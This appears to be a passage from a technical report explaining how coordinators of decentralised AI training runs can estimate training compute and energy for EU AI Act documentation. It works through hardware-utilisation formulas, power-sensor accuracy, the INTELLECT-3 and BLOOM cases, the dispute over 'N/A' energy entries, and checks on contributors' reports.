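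There is a good case for the Commission's shorter list. A coordinator can work out most of it from the training record, whereas a full count would require the history of every experiment, including those that contributors ran on their own. The 10^23 threshold is also based on eight models whose compute the Commission estimated from their training tokens or chip-hours, without adding earlier research. Comparing a much broader total with the same threshold would make the threshold stricter without anyone having decided that it should be. Casper and colleagues themselves warn that rigorous accounting adds to the regulatory burden and risks exposing sensitive information.

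There is little reason to count abandoned experiments in any case. Erben and colleagues compare them to earlier published research, which also helps later models without becoming part of them. Erben and colleagues also disagree with the third principle, which would exempt safety training, because training meant to make a model safer can also make it more capable, and developers would argue over which runs were for safety. The Commission does not exempt safety training, but it does exempt purely diagnostic work such as safety testing.

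The exclusion of teacher models is harder to defend. The Commission can still designate a model below 10^25 operations as having systemic risk, which offers some protection against a powerful student with a low count, but it has to notice the model first. A coordinator is free to volunteer information about the teacher. In line with the fifth principle, the project's compute file can have one line for each activity, giving a description, the calculation, any estimates, the total and whether the coordinator counted the activity. A line for the teacher would give its name, who trained it and its published compute, marked as excluded under paragraph 122.

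## Counting operations from hardware use

A coordinator can also estimate training compute from the machines, which helps when the training record is incomplete. The European Commission gives this formula in paragraph 127:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the time in seconds that they were in use, H the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and U the utilisation, the share of that peak the chips achieved. One of the Commission's worked examples is a language model that took 370,000 GPU-hours to train on H100s, or about 1.3 × 10^9 chip-seconds. With a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second and an assumed utilisation of 50%, the Commission calculates 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

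### Where each number comes from

N and L come from the contributors' session records, or from cloud bills where a contributor sent none. Only the product of N and L matters, so the coordinator can add up chip-seconds without working out an average number of chips. H comes from the chip maker's specifications.

Nobody publishes U for a particular project's machines, so the coordinator has to measure it. It multiplies the tokens a machine processes per second by the FLOP needed per token, then divides by the combined peak speed of the machine's chips. An INTELLECT-1 node had eight H100s and processed about 105 million tokens in 38 minutes, or 46,000 a second. At 6 × 10^10 FLOP per token, the node performed 2.8 × 10^15 FLOP per second out of a combined peak of 7.9 × 10^15, so utilisation was about 35%, or 40% with the attention correction.

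If the coordinator measures U from the whole run's token count, the formula only returns the architecture-based estimate, because the hours and peak speeds cancel out. For a separate estimate, the coordinator should measure U by timing a few hundred steps on each type of chip, then apply those values to all the logged training hours. The total will include work that never reached the training record.

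Erben and colleagues put utilisation in language model training at between 20% and 60%. If a coordinator assumes the midpoint, 40%, the true figure could be lower or higher by half, well outside the Commission's 30% margin. Measuring utilisation on even one machine of each type would usually be better than guessing.

The assumed utilisation can also determine whether the law applies. Another of the European Commission's examples is an image model trained for 200,000 GPU-hours on A100s, older data-centre chips with a peak of 300 TFLOP per second each. The Commission took the hours from the model's published description but had to assume the utilisation. At the 50% it assumed, the total is 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP, just above the threshold for a general-purpose model. At 40%, it would be 8.6 × 10^22 FLOP, below the threshold.

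### Fleets with several kinds of chip

The formula becomes unreliable when different chips work for different lengths of time. Suppose a project uses 100 H100s for ten days and 1,000 RTX 4090s, a gaming card, for one day:

| | H100 | RTX 4090 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 100 | 1,000 |
| Days in use | 10 | 1 |
| Chip-seconds | 8.64 × 10^7 | 8.64 × 10^7 |
| Peak speed (TFLOP per second) | 989 | 165 |
| Total at peak speed | 8.5 × 10^22 FLOP | 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP |

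The two groups together could have performed 1.0 × 10^23 FLOP at full speed. Accounting for utilisation would reduce this figure, but leaving it out makes the problem easier to see.

Under paragraph 126 of the guidelines, providers with mixed hardware should average the peak speeds, weighted by the number of chips of each type. There are ten times as many RTX 4090s as chips of the other type, so this average is 240 TFLOP per second. Multiplying it by the 1.73 × 10^8 chip-seconds in the log gives 4.1 × 10^22 FLOP, which is 58% too low. Both types supplied the same number of chip-seconds, so the correct average is halfway between their speeds, at 577 TFLOP per second.

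A coordinator who instead enters 1,100 chips for the full ten days gets 2.3 × 10^23 FLOP, more than twice the correct total. At 45% utilisation, this mistake would put the project just over the 10^23 threshold, even though its real total would be 4.5 × 10^22.

The European Commission does limit the simple formula to cases where every chip runs for the whole period. Otherwise, under paragraph 128, the provider should apply it separately to each period with a constant number of chips and add the results. If the RTX 4090s took part on the first day, the calculation is:

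- Day 1: 1,100 chips × 86,400 seconds × 240 TFLOP per second = 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP
- Days 2 to 10: 100 chips × 777,600 seconds × 989 TFLOP per second = 7.7 × 10^22 FLOP

These add up to the correct 1.0 × 10^23. The coordinator should also start a new period whenever the mix of chips changes, even if the number of chips stays the same. For example, replacing ten H100s with ten RTX 4090s reduces the fleet's speed.

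The hardware in an open run may change many times a day. Pluralis-8B had 1,276 arrivals and departures, each of which could start a new period. Summing over sessions instead of periods is simpler and gives the same answer. For each session, the coordinator multiplies the number of chips by the training time, the peak speed and the utilisation for that chip type, then adds up the results for all sessions. A spreadsheet can do this with one row per session.

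Averaging utilisation across a mixed fleet causes a similar error. Suppose the H100s in the example reach 40% utilisation and the RTX 4090s, on slower connections, reach 20%. The true total is 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP. An average weighted by number of chips is about 22%, which gives 2.2 × 10^22 FLOP. Weighting by chip-hours raises the average to 30%, but the total is still 19% too low, because an H100 can perform six times as many operations per hour as an RTX 4090.

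Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators accept aggregated figures, such as average utilisation and total running time, because a log for every chip in a very large cluster would be unwieldy. Aggregated figures work well when the chips are identical, but a mix of chips needs separate figures for each type.

### Finding the right peak speed

Chip makers publish several peak speeds for the same chip, and the largest is rarely the right one. These are Nvidia's figures for ordinary 16-bit training, with the larger figures that coordinators may find first:

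| Chip | 16-bit peak (TFLOP per second) | 16-bit peak with sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| H100, SXM version | 989 | 1,979 |
| H100, PCIe version | 756 | 1,513 |
| H200 | 989 | 1,979 |
| B200 | 2,250 | 4,500 |
| RTX 4090 | 165 | 330 |
| RTX 5090 | 210 | 419 |

The figures in the last column assume *sparse* arithmetic, in which two of every four numbers in a matrix are zero and the chip skips them. Ordinary training doesn't skip numbers this way, so multiplying the sparse figure by a utilisation measured against the ordinary figure doubles the estimate. Nvidia's data-centre brochures often print the sparse figure in the main table and explain it in a footnote.

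Peak speed also depends on numerical precision. Chips perform about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, so Erben and colleagues advise using the peak speed for the number format of the training phase. A run that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers halfway through needs a different H for each half. They also suggest using the peak for the smallest format when several programs in different formats share a chip. This may overstate the total, but it is the cautious choice for a project monitoring its total against a threshold.

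The log should record the full product name, which the driver reports, because "H100" alone could refer to versions with different peaks. The PCIe version, which plugs into an ordinary server slot, has a peak about a quarter lower than the SXM version, which sits on a special board.

An error in the peak speed H cancels out if the utilisation U was calculated from the same H. A chip that achieves 400 TFLOP per second has a utilisation of about 40% against a peak of 989 and about 20% against a peak of 1,979, and H times U is about 400 in both cases. The estimate can be wrong if H comes from a brochure and U from someone else's paper, because the paper may assume a different peak. A coordinator who has measured a chip's actual speed can instead multiply that speed by the training time.

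### What "utilisation" can mean

At least four measurements go by this name:

| Measurement | What it is a share of | Suitable as U? |
|---|---|---|
| Model FLOP utilisation (MFU) | Peak speed, counting only the operations the model requires | Yes |
| Hardware FLOP utilisation (HFU) | Peak speed, counting repeated operations too | Only after removing the repeats |
| "GPU utilisation" in monitoring tools | Time in which the chip ran any program | No |
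| "Compute utilization" in some papers on decentralised training | Time spent training, not exchanging updates | No |

The monitoring tool's utilisation percentage causes the largest errors. An H100 has 132 processing units, and the tool can display 100% while a small program keeps only one of them busy. If a contributor reports 98% but the chip reached 35% of its peak, using 98% in the formula makes the result 2.8 times too high. The percentage is even less useful if the contributor runs something else on the same chip, because, as Erben and colleagues note, the tool cannot divide it between programs.

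Covenant-72B's 94.5% is a share of time, so its utilisation must be calculated from other published facts. A participant with eight B200s processed 11.8 million tokens in each 20-minute training period, which took about 5.1 × 10^18 FLOP. That is 5.4 × 10^14 FLOP per second per chip, or 24% of the B200's peak. Participants with more than eight chips would have had lower utilisation.

| Run | While training | Including exchanges |
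|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 35% | 29% |
| Covenant-72B | 24% | 22% |

Both runs used data-centre chips, and both rows leave out the attention correction. The two estimates fall in the lower half of the range that Erben and colleagues give for language models, well below the 50% in the Commission's examples. A project that used the Commission's assumption for a run like Covenant-72B would roughly double its estimated operation count.

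### Waiting and repeated work

L and U must cover the same hours. The coordinator can combine all connected time with an average utilisation that includes waiting, or training time with the utilisation during training. For INTELLECT-1, applying the 35% utilisation during training to all connected time would have overstated the total by about 22%, because each 38 minutes of training came with 8.3 minutes of exchange.

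Slow home connections make this error larger. Suppose a gaming computer trains for 20 minutes at 30% utilisation, then spends 40 minutes uploading its update. Its average utilisation over the hour is 10%, so using 30% for the whole hour would triple the operation count. The coordinator can use the status field in each contributor's reports to leave out the upload time. Conventional clusters lose much less to interruptions. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that chip failures lowered utilisation by about 1% when Meta trained Llama 3.

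When a training run recomputes activations, the chips perform about 8 FLOP per parameter per token, but the Commission counts only 6. A hardware FLOP utilisation of 40% then corresponds to a model FLOP utilisation of 30%, so using the hardware figure would inflate the count by a third, more than the Commission's margin of error. If the training software reports only one utilisation figure, the coordinator needs to check the documentation to see whether the figure includes recomputation.

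Chip-hours also include time spent on rejected updates, steps lost in a restart, evaluations and failed experiments, some of which the Commission lets providers leave out. Erben and colleagues see a basic limit in the hardware-based method, which covers every technique but cannot attribute operations to any one of them. They recommend that rules not exclude particular techniques, though the Commission later excluded several. A coordinator can reduce the problem by running evaluations and experiments on separate machines, or at least in separately labelled sessions.

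### INTELLECT-3 and the one-third rule

Whether Prime Intellect counts as the provider of INTELLECT-3 can depend on utilisation. The company built the model on GLM-4.5-Air, an openly published Chinese model, and would become the provider of the modified model if its additional training took more than a third of the original model's training compute.

*INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) reports that the work took two months on 512 H200s in a single cluster. Because the chips are identical and in one place, none of the problems of a mixed fleet arise.

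The original model's compute can be estimated from its active parameters and training tokens. *GLM-4.5* (2025), a technical report by Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, lists 106 billion parameters for GLM-4.5-Air, of which 12 billion are active for each token. It gives 23 trillion training tokens for the larger GLM-4.5 model. If the Air version trained on the same amount, the 6PD formula gives 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, and one third of that is 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

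Running 512 H200s at peak speed for 60 days would produce 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP. The table applies different utilisations to that total:

| Utilisation | Compute | Share of the original's compute | Above one third? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP | 16% | No |
| 20% | 5.2 × 10^23 FLOP | 32% | No |
| 30% | 7.9 × 10^23 FLOP | 48% | Yes |
| 40% | 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP | 63% | Yes |
| 50% | 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 79% | Yes |

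Prime Intellect would count as a provider if the assumed hardware utilisation were above 21%, which is near the bottom of the normal range. An outsider who assumed an ordinary 40% would conclude that the company had become a provider by a wide margin.

That conclusion is probably wrong, because not all of those chip-hours went into training the final model. Senghaas and colleagues include "multiple ablations" in the two months, which are experiments that change one part of the method to see its effect. The team also ran benchmark tests during training on the same chips that generated practice answers. The Commission excludes both kinds of work.

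The total depends most on whether it includes generating the practice answers that the model learned from. During reinforcement learning, the team used 60 of the cluster's 64 nodes, with 16 updating the model and 44 generating these answers. If generation does not count, only the 128 chips in the 16 updating nodes contributed to the total in this phase. Even if they had run for the entire two months, they would have needed 84% utilisation, well above the normal range, to pass the one-third threshold.

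GLM-4.5-Air is far below 10^25 FLOP, so the narrower definition of training compute applies, and its wording favours leaving out the compute used to generate training data. Erben and colleagues make a good case for including it, using the example of AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Choosing each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, while training on it took about 10^11, so a count without the games would miss more than 99% of the compute. They add that data generated this way would be of little use for training another model. This describes INTELLECT-3 well. Its software discarded any answer that more than eight successive versions of the model had helped to write, because older answers no longer matched the model being trained.

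Judging by its token counts, the answer for INTELLECT-3 is probably the same either way. Senghaas and colleagues list about 217 billion tokens for the first stage of fine-tuning. The second stage used at most 441 billion, and probably far fewer, since it lasted only 800 steps. Each reinforcement learning step used 4,096 answers of up to 65,536 tokens and took about 1,500 seconds, so two months spent only on reinforcement learning would have produced at most 930 billion tokens. Training on all these tokens would take 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP, and generating the answers would add 2 × 10^22. The total would be about 8% of the original's compute.

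Attention adds much more compute than usual because the texts were long. If every text had filled the available context, the total would rise to about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, or 31% of the original's compute with the same correction. The real share must be lower, since many texts were shorter and reinforcement learning did not take up the whole two months. The main gap in this estimate is the number of discarded answers, which the team does not report.

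Software settings also affected the hours. INTELLECT-3's answer-generating machines normally received new parameters partway through an answer and continued generating it. When the team switched this feature off, each step took more than twice as long. Assuming the same utilisation for both settings would therefore more than double the estimated compute per step, even though the model learned from the same number of answers.

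A coordinator planning a similar run should keep separate logs for the chips that train the model and the chips that generate practice answers, and measure utilisation for each group. Utilisation is often much lower during generation because the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory for each new token. With separate logs, the project can report a total with or without the practice answers if the AI Office asks.

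## Measuring or estimating energy

The energy figure starts from the same GPU-hours as the hardware-based estimate. To convert them into megawatt-hours, the coordinator needs the machines' power draw, and the measured value depends heavily on where the reading is taken.

### The chip, the server and the building

Nvidia rates its eight-chip H100 server at up to 10.2 kilowatts, of which the chips account for 5.6. If the building uses another 0.3 kilowatt-hours on cooling and other overheads for every kilowatt-hour that reaches the server, an hour of training at full power uses 5.6 kilowatt-hours measured at the chips, 10.2 at the server's plugs and 13.3 at the building's supply.

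A chip reading covers the whole graphics card or module, including the memory mounted on it, but nothing else in the machine.

A reading for the whole server also covers the main processors, main memory, storage, network cards, fans and power-supply losses. Many data-centre servers have sensors in their power supplies, and some racks have power strips that meter each outlet. An external meter is more accurate, but it has to cover every power supply. *Guidelines for the Quality Assessment of Energy-Aware NAS Benchmarks* (2025) describes a test server with four H100s, whose four power supplies were all connected to a calibrated laboratory meter. A meter on only one supply would have recorded roughly a quarter of the load. Server readings leave out the switches between machines, shared storage and the cooling plant.

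Data centres express the remaining overhead as power usage effectiveness (PUE), the building's total electricity divided by the electricity that reaches the computing equipment. The building in the example has a PUE of 1.3. Operators usually publish a yearly average, so the true value for a run in July may be higher. PUE applies to the server reading, because a chip reading leaves out the electricity used by the rest of the server. In the example, multiplying the chip reading by PUE would give 7.3 kilowatt-hours instead of 13.3.

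Neither Annex XI nor the Code's form specifies which of the three levels to report, so two honest providers with identical machines could report figures that differ by a factor of 2.4. The building level is the most complete. A provider that cannot give a figure for that level should state in the form's box for the measurement method which level it used.

### How far to trust the sensor in the chip

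Most coordinators will depend on readings from the chips' own sensors, because contributors' software can collect them without extra equipment. In *Part-time Power Measurements*, Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023) ran the most thorough test of Nvidia's built-in sensor, on more than 70 GPUs from 12 generations. They wrote a program that switches a chip between heavy load and idle at set intervals. They had physical access to 20 of the GPUs, so for those they could also place their own meter between the power supply and the card.

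On the A100, the driver publishes a new power reading every 100 milliseconds, but each reading averages only 25 milliseconds of that interval. For example, a chip that repeatedly draws 400 watts for 25 milliseconds and then 100 watts for 75 milliseconds averages 175 watts. Its reading would be 400 watts if the sensor's window always coincided with the burst, and 100 watts if the window always fell in the quiet period. When Yang and colleagues ran the same short program repeatedly on an A100, the readings ranged from 80 to 200 watts.

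They then measured the energy of nine real workloads, including image recognition and language processing. Running each workload once and trusting the readings gave an average error of 39%. The error fell to about 5% when they ran each workload many times, added small pauses to shift its timing, and discarded the first readings.

Training lasts for weeks, so a power sensor collects many readings without extra effort. At ten readings a second, it takes 864,000 a day, and these will capture busy and quiet moments in roughly the right proportions unless the work repeats in step with the sensor. *PowerSensor3* (2025) describes how researchers who study short programs have to make them run several orders of magnitude longer to collect enough readings. A coordinator needs to be careful only with short tests, such as measuring power over a few training steps to find a chip's typical power.

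The remaining 5% error does not shrink with time. It comes mainly from small resistors on the card, whose resistance varies between cards. Nvidia's documentation gave the error as 5 watts either way, but Yang and colleagues found it to be proportional to power draw, so the reading for a 700-watt chip can be off by 35 watts. In their energy tests, an RTX 3090 read about 4.6% low and an A100 5.4% low. The errors may partly cancel out across a large fleet, but this is not guaranteed.

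The type of chip and the driver version also matter:

- **RTX 4090 and most RTX 30-series cards.** With current drivers, the default reading averages the whole of the previous second. Gaming cards therefore have better coverage than the far more expensive A100.
- **H100.** The "instant" reading covers 25 milliseconds in every 100. The default is a one-second average, but Yang and colleagues describe it as a running average of the instant readings, so it may have the same gaps.
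- **GH200**, which combines a GPU and a main processor in one package and is the chip in Germany's JUPITER supercomputer. Its "instant" reading appears to include the processor and memory, while its "average" reading covers only the GPU. Two contributors with the same machine could report different things under the same heading.

Yang and colleagues finished their tests before Nvidia released the B200 and the RTX 5090, so their figures may not apply to these chips, which were used for much of the training of Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B. Contributors' software should record the driver version and the name of the reading it uses.

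The driver's running energy total is better than a series of power readings. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) uses it for its main energy figure because power readings averaged over a second hide short changes in activity. If a card always reads 5% low, using the total does not correct the error.

### CodeCarbon against the wall socket

CodeCarbon is a free program that reads the power of the GPU and main processor at short intervals and adds up the energy. If it cannot read a component's power, it assumes 50% of the rated maximum, according to *The Environmental Cost of LLMs in AIED* (2026). CodeCarbon is easy to add to training software, so it is an obvious choice for a volunteer project.

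Fischer (2025), in *Ground-Truthing AI Energy Consumption*, compared CodeCarbon with a plug-in meter. He ran 50 image and language models on one workstation with an RTX 4090 and recorded the meter's display with a camera. CodeCarbon's estimates rose and fell with the meter's readings but were 20–30% too low, because the tool does not measure power supply losses, cooling or other attached devices. Fischer also tested the simpler method of multiplying running time by a fixed power, which was wrong by up to 40% in either direction.

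Part of the second error arises because the calculator Fischer tested assumes a fixed 300 watts for the GPU. Nvidia rates the RTX 4090 at 450 watts, and the whole machine drew up to 534 watts at the wall. A coordinator who has to use rated power should take it from the exact card's specification.

Fischer's models were answering questions and classifying images, not training. *How to estimate carbon footprint when training deep learning models?* (2023) covers training and gives somewhat better results:

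| Machine | Experiment | CodeCarbon's figure as a share of the meter's |
|---|---|---|
| Personal computer | 1 | 85% |
| Personal computer | 2 | 88% |
| Grid5000 research cluster | 1 | 96% |
| Grid5000 research cluster | 2 | 80% |
| University server | 1 | 102% |

The meters on the personal computer and the university server took only one reading during the first experiment, so the 85% and 102% results are less reliable. The other three results range from 80% to 96%. CarbonTracker, a similar tool, reported 64–85% of the metered energy in the same tests.

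A project that has only CodeCarbon figures can correct them by scaling them up. A figure that is 20% too low needs an increase of 25%, and one that is 30% too low needs an increase of 43%. The corrected figure covers the whole server or home computer, but not the building's own energy use.

Energy estimates for machines without a GPU call for more caution. When Fischer ran image models on the main processor alone, the errors in both methods were almost always more than ten times as large. A server reading or the cloud firm's own energy figure is a better source than CodeCarbon for machines like those that only passed text along in the Pluralis-8B run.

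### The fallback formula

Where readings are missing, the coordinator can estimate energy from the time the chips were in use:

energy = GPU-hours × average power per chip × server overhead × PUE

With power in kilowatts, the result is in kilowatt-hours, and dividing by 1,000 gives megawatt-hours. Server overhead is the power of the whole machine divided by the power of its GPUs. For the H100 server at full load, it is 10.2 ÷ 5.6, or about 1.8.

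No official source prescribes values for a project that lacks its own. These are reasonable working assumptions:

| Term | Data-centre server | Home computer |
|---|---|---|
| Average chip power, as a share of the rated maximum | 50–100%, typically 75% | 50–100%, typically 75% |
| Server overhead | 1.3–1.8, typically 1.5 | 1.2–1.6, typically 1.4 |
| PUE | 1.1–1.6, typically 1.3 | 1.0–1.3, typically 1.1 |

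Covenant-72B's active participants supplied roughly 380,000 chip-hours, if each had eight B200s. Nvidia rates the B200 at about 1 kilowatt. The typical values give:

380,000 × 0.75 × 1.5 × 1.3 ≈ 560,000 kilowatt-hours, or 560 MWh

Using the low end of every range gives 270 MWh and the high end 1,100 MWh, a fourfold spread. If the participants had reported their chips' energy, only the two overheads would be uncertain and the spread would be twofold. If the server overhead were also known, only PUE would be uncertain and the spread would be a factor of about 1.5. Chip readings are the first thing to collect because they narrow the estimate most.

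The overhead ratio rises as chip power falls, because fans, main processors and memory use much the same power whether the GPUs are busy or half idle. If the rest of a home computer draws 120 watts, the overhead is 1.3 when the GPU draws 400 watts and 1.6 when it draws 200. Combining the lowest chip power with the lowest overhead therefore makes the bottom of the range a little too low.

The 24% utilisation estimated for Covenant-72B should not go into the formula as the average chip power, because a chip that spends much of its time moving data can draw most of its rated power while doing little arithmetic. Entering 24% instead of 75% would cut the estimate by about two thirds. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) investigates a more careful way to predict power from utilisation when simulating systems that have no sensor to read. It still uses readings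 from real chips as its reference, and its appendix checks those readings against wall power for two devices.

The hours should cover all the time that machines were connected to the run, including work on updates that the coordinator later rejected. The Commission lists work that providers may leave out when counting compute, but there is no equivalent list for energy. Counting only the 260,000 chip-hours of accepted participants would reduce the Covenant-72B estimate from 560 to 380 MWh.

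### What nobody can know about a home contributor

A coordinator can get a home machine's GPU-hours from session records and its chip energy from the driver. It can't measure the server overhead unless the contributor has a plug-in meter, because an ordinary gaming computer has no sensor for the whole machine's power use. The building overhead is effectively unknowable, because households don't meter cooling separately and the contributor may not remember whether the air conditioning was on.

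Nearly all the electricity a computer uses becomes heat in the room. A typical air conditioner uses about 1 kilowatt-hour to remove 3 kilowatt-hours of heat, so cooling a room only because of the computer adds about a third to the computer's energy use. Without air conditioning the addition is close to zero, so the home values in the table run from 1.0 to 1.3. In winter the computer may save the household some heating, but the training has still used the electricity.

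*The Environmental Cost of LLMs in AIED* proposes a "PUE-equivalent" for local machines to improve software estimates like CodeCarbon's. A single multiplier for everything that software misses is practical for home computers, as long as the coordinator doesn't also apply a server overhead.

A small sample of meters can replace most of the guesswork about the rest of the machine. Fischer notes that a basic plug-in meter costs less than €10, and his method needs only pictures of its display at the start and end of a session. A coordinator could do the following:

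1. Ask about ten contributors, with the most common kinds of machine, to run the computer through a meter for 24 hours.
2. Collect a photograph of the display at the start and another at the end.
3. Divide each meter's total by the energy that the chip recorded over the same period.
4. Apply the average ratio for each kind of machine to everyone else's chip readings.

If a meter shows 11.2 kilowatt-hours and the chip recorded 8.4, the ratio is 1.33. If ratios typically differ by 10% between similar machines, the average from ten machines will be accurate to about 3%. Scaling chip readings by this average also corrects much of the chips' sensor error, provided the sampled cards are typical.

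Slow connections create a larger problem than either overhead. The gaming computer that trains for 20 minutes and then uploads for 40 might draw 520 watts at the wall while training and 110 while uploading. In an hour it would use 173 watt-hours for training and 73 for uploading, or 247 in total after rounding. Counting only the training time would leave out 30% of the electricity, while applying the training power to the whole hour would give 520 watt-hours, more than twice the true figure. The energy count therefore needs to include the upload time at the lower power, although the operation count can leave it out.

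Consumer graphics cards are not always in homes. Many of the gaming cards in the Pluralis-8B run were probably in rented or professional machines, where the data-centre overhead values fit better. The coordinator should choose the overheads according to whether the contributor reports owning or renting the machine, rather than from the chip's name.

### BLOOM and a cooperative hardware owner

The best-known energy study of a collaborative model avoided most of these difficulties because one public institution ran all the machines. BigScience trained BLOOM on 384 A100s in the French supercomputer Jean Zay for almost four months in 2022. In *Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM*, published the following year, Sasha Luccioni, Sylvain Viguier and Anne-Laure Ligozat estimated that training used about 1.08 million GPU-hours and 433 MWh.

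The 433 MWh figure was calculated rather than metered, by multiplying GPU-hours by 400 watts, the A100's rated maximum. It therefore overstates the chips' consumption if they averaged less than that. It also excludes the rest of the servers and the building. Applying Jean Zay's PUE of 1.2 raises the total to 520 MWh, which still excludes the main processors, memory and fans. Any overestimate for the chips would offset these omissions to some extent, but the extent can't be worked out from the published total.

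BigScience could make a fuller estimate because the computing centre gave it data on the infrastructure and on the machines' idle power. The study estimated that the chips' electricity during training produced 24.7 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, a figure an outsider could have reproduced from the GPU-hours alone. Adding idle power, infrastructure power and the manufacture of the equipment raised the estimate to 50.5 tonnes, which an outsider could not have reproduced without more data.

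Fischer lists the BLOOM study among those whose CodeCarbon figures are probably too low. This criticism applies to the study's separate measurement of the finished model in use, not to the 433 MWh figure, which did not come from CodeCarbon.

For BLOOM, an agreement with one computing centre was enough to obtain information about energy use. The coordinator of a run like Covenant-72B would need the same information from at least 70 participants, some of whom would have to ask a cloud firm for it. The Code of Practice's provision for hardware owners who do not supply this information has caused a dispute.

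### The dispute over missing data

The Code's *Model Documentation Form* lets a provider enter "N/A" if it cannot estimate its training energy "due to the lack of critical information from a compute or hardware provider". The Act requires a "known or estimated" figure and has no such exception.

The wording in the Act was a compromise. *AI, Climate, and Regulation* (2024) describes how negotiators weakened the environmental provisions that the European Parliament had wanted in June 2023, especially those on the energy that models consume in use. Irina Orssich, the Commission's head of AI policy, said that energy had come up in the negotiations but that "it was hardly possible to measure it" (Euronews, 2024). The agreed provision therefore allows estimates.

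Bertuzzi's *EU lawmaker slams AI Act's code of practice over energy consumption 'loophole'* (2025) reports that in July, as soon as the Code was final, Sergey Lagodinsky called the exemption a violation of the Act and urged the Commission to fix it when it assessed the Code. Lagodinsky is a German Green member of the European Parliament who had followed the Act through the legislative process. The Commission accepted the Code with the exemption in place. Lagodinsky then complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. He argued that the exemption breaches the Act's binding text and makes the transparency duty unenforceable, according to Bertuzzi's *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act’s energy disclosure application* (2025). The Green Software Foundation, a non-profit that promotes lower-carbon software, also calls the exemption a loophole.

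The Commission argued that it can only decide whether the Code as a whole is adequate, and cannot amend it as Lagodinsky had proposed, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*. Lagodinsky had also suggested that the Commission approve the Code through an implementing act, a formal decision that would give it general validity across the EU.

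Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho opened an inquiry on 19 February 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies between guidelines on AI Act*). She asked the Commission to respond to the specific concerns about energy reporting and to explain why it could not assess individual parts of the Code and how it would decide whether to adopt an implementing act. She closed the inquiry on 8 October 2026, and the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (2026) announced the result. The Ombudsman's decisions do not bind the Commission, and this one could not by itself remove "N/A" from the form.

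Lagodinsky's argument fits the text better. A provider may derive energy from compute, and any provider who completes the form will have a compute figure, because the form always requires one. For a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, the chips would have used about 490 MWh if they were H100s or about 900 MWh if they were A100s, assuming 40% utilisation and full power. A provider who did not know which of the two a cloud firm had used could still report a rough figure and explain the uncertainty.

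The Commission's position is also weaker than it looks, because judging the whole Code involves judging whether its parts satisfy the Act. Even if the Commission could not edit the Code, it could set its own calculation method under Article 53(5).

An estimate with a stated range is more useful than "N/A", which doesn't give readers even the order of magnitude. There is still a practical case for the exemption. Two significant figures make a guess look like a measurement, and a table that mixes metered figures with guesses wrong by a factor of two or three could mislead anyone who compares models. Stating a range deals with this problem. A small project may also have no way to make a cloud firm supply the data, but that is a reason to put duties on hardware owners.

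Estimating energy use is safer for a decentralised project than writing "N/A". The Code cannot override the Act, so a provider who writes "N/A" could complete the form correctly and still face a claim that it has not met Annex XI. A project that does write "N/A" should at least list the chips it knows about and the hours they ran.

### Waiting for an official method

Article 53(5) allows the Commission to adopt delegated acts, which are binding rules that fill in the details of a law, on how to measure and calculate the compute and energy entries in Annex XI. Their purpose is to make the documentation comparable and verifiable. Parliament and the EU's member governments normally have three months to object before a delegated act takes effect. The Code's form requires providers to describe their own method only if there is no such act.

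In April 2026 the Commission opened a consultation on the energy consumption and emissions of AI, with a deadline of 15 May, according to MLex's *AI model providers asked to contribute to EU study on energy consumption* (2026). Jones (2026), in *AI energy consumption and data centre rating under spotlight*, reports that it also opened a parallel consultation on rating data centres. The AI consultation was part of a study the Commission had ordered. Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement* says the responses will help refine the study, develop a measurement framework for the Act's energy objectives and design a possible energy label for AI. The study covers both training and later use of a model, whereas the current form asks for energy only for training and for FLOP for later use.

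The Commission does not appear to have adopted a delegated act under Article 53(5) as of early December 2026. The consultation was only a preliminary step and did not commit the Commission to a date.

An official method could help decentralised projects by specifying which of the three levels to report and whether to include rejected work. But a method designed for data centres could make their position worse, because it might require readings from whole servers or buildings, which most home contributors cannot provide. To work for decentralised training, the method would need to provide default overheads for home computers or let projects use a metered sample.

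Until then, the coordinator should store GPU-hours, chip energy, server overhead and PUE as separate numbers for each type of machine. If the Commission later chooses a different level or default value, the project can recalculate its total in minutes. With only the final megawatt-hours, it would have to ask its contributors for the missing data.

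## Checking what contributors report

Contributors can report wrong token counts, hours and power readings by mistake. Someone may enter the wrong chip type, an overheating card may slow down, or a machine may keep training an outdated copy of the model. Networks that pay for work also give people a reason to claim more than they did. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) mentions contributors who change their settings in good faith to earn more and end up sending faulty updates.

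The coordinator cannot inspect the machines, so most checks examine the work that comes back from them.

### Scoring each update

Covenant-72B used a scoring system called Gauntlet, which its developers had first tried on a model with 1.2 billion parameters. It relies on validators, machines that hold their own copy of the model and judge the updates that contributors send. In each round, a validator does the following:

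1. It looks for simple faults in a large group of updates, such as late arrival or the wrong format. It also compares a few of each contributor's parameters with its own, to see whether that contributor's copy of the model is out of date.
2. It picks a smaller group at random (five contributors per round in the 1.2-billion-parameter run) and measures the model's prediction error on some random text before and after applying each update.
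3. It repeats the measurement on the text it had assigned to that contributor. An update should help most on the text used to produce it. If it doesn't, the contributor may have copied someone else's update.
4. It ranks the group, adjusts each contributor's long-term rating and selects the best-rated contributors for the next change to the model.

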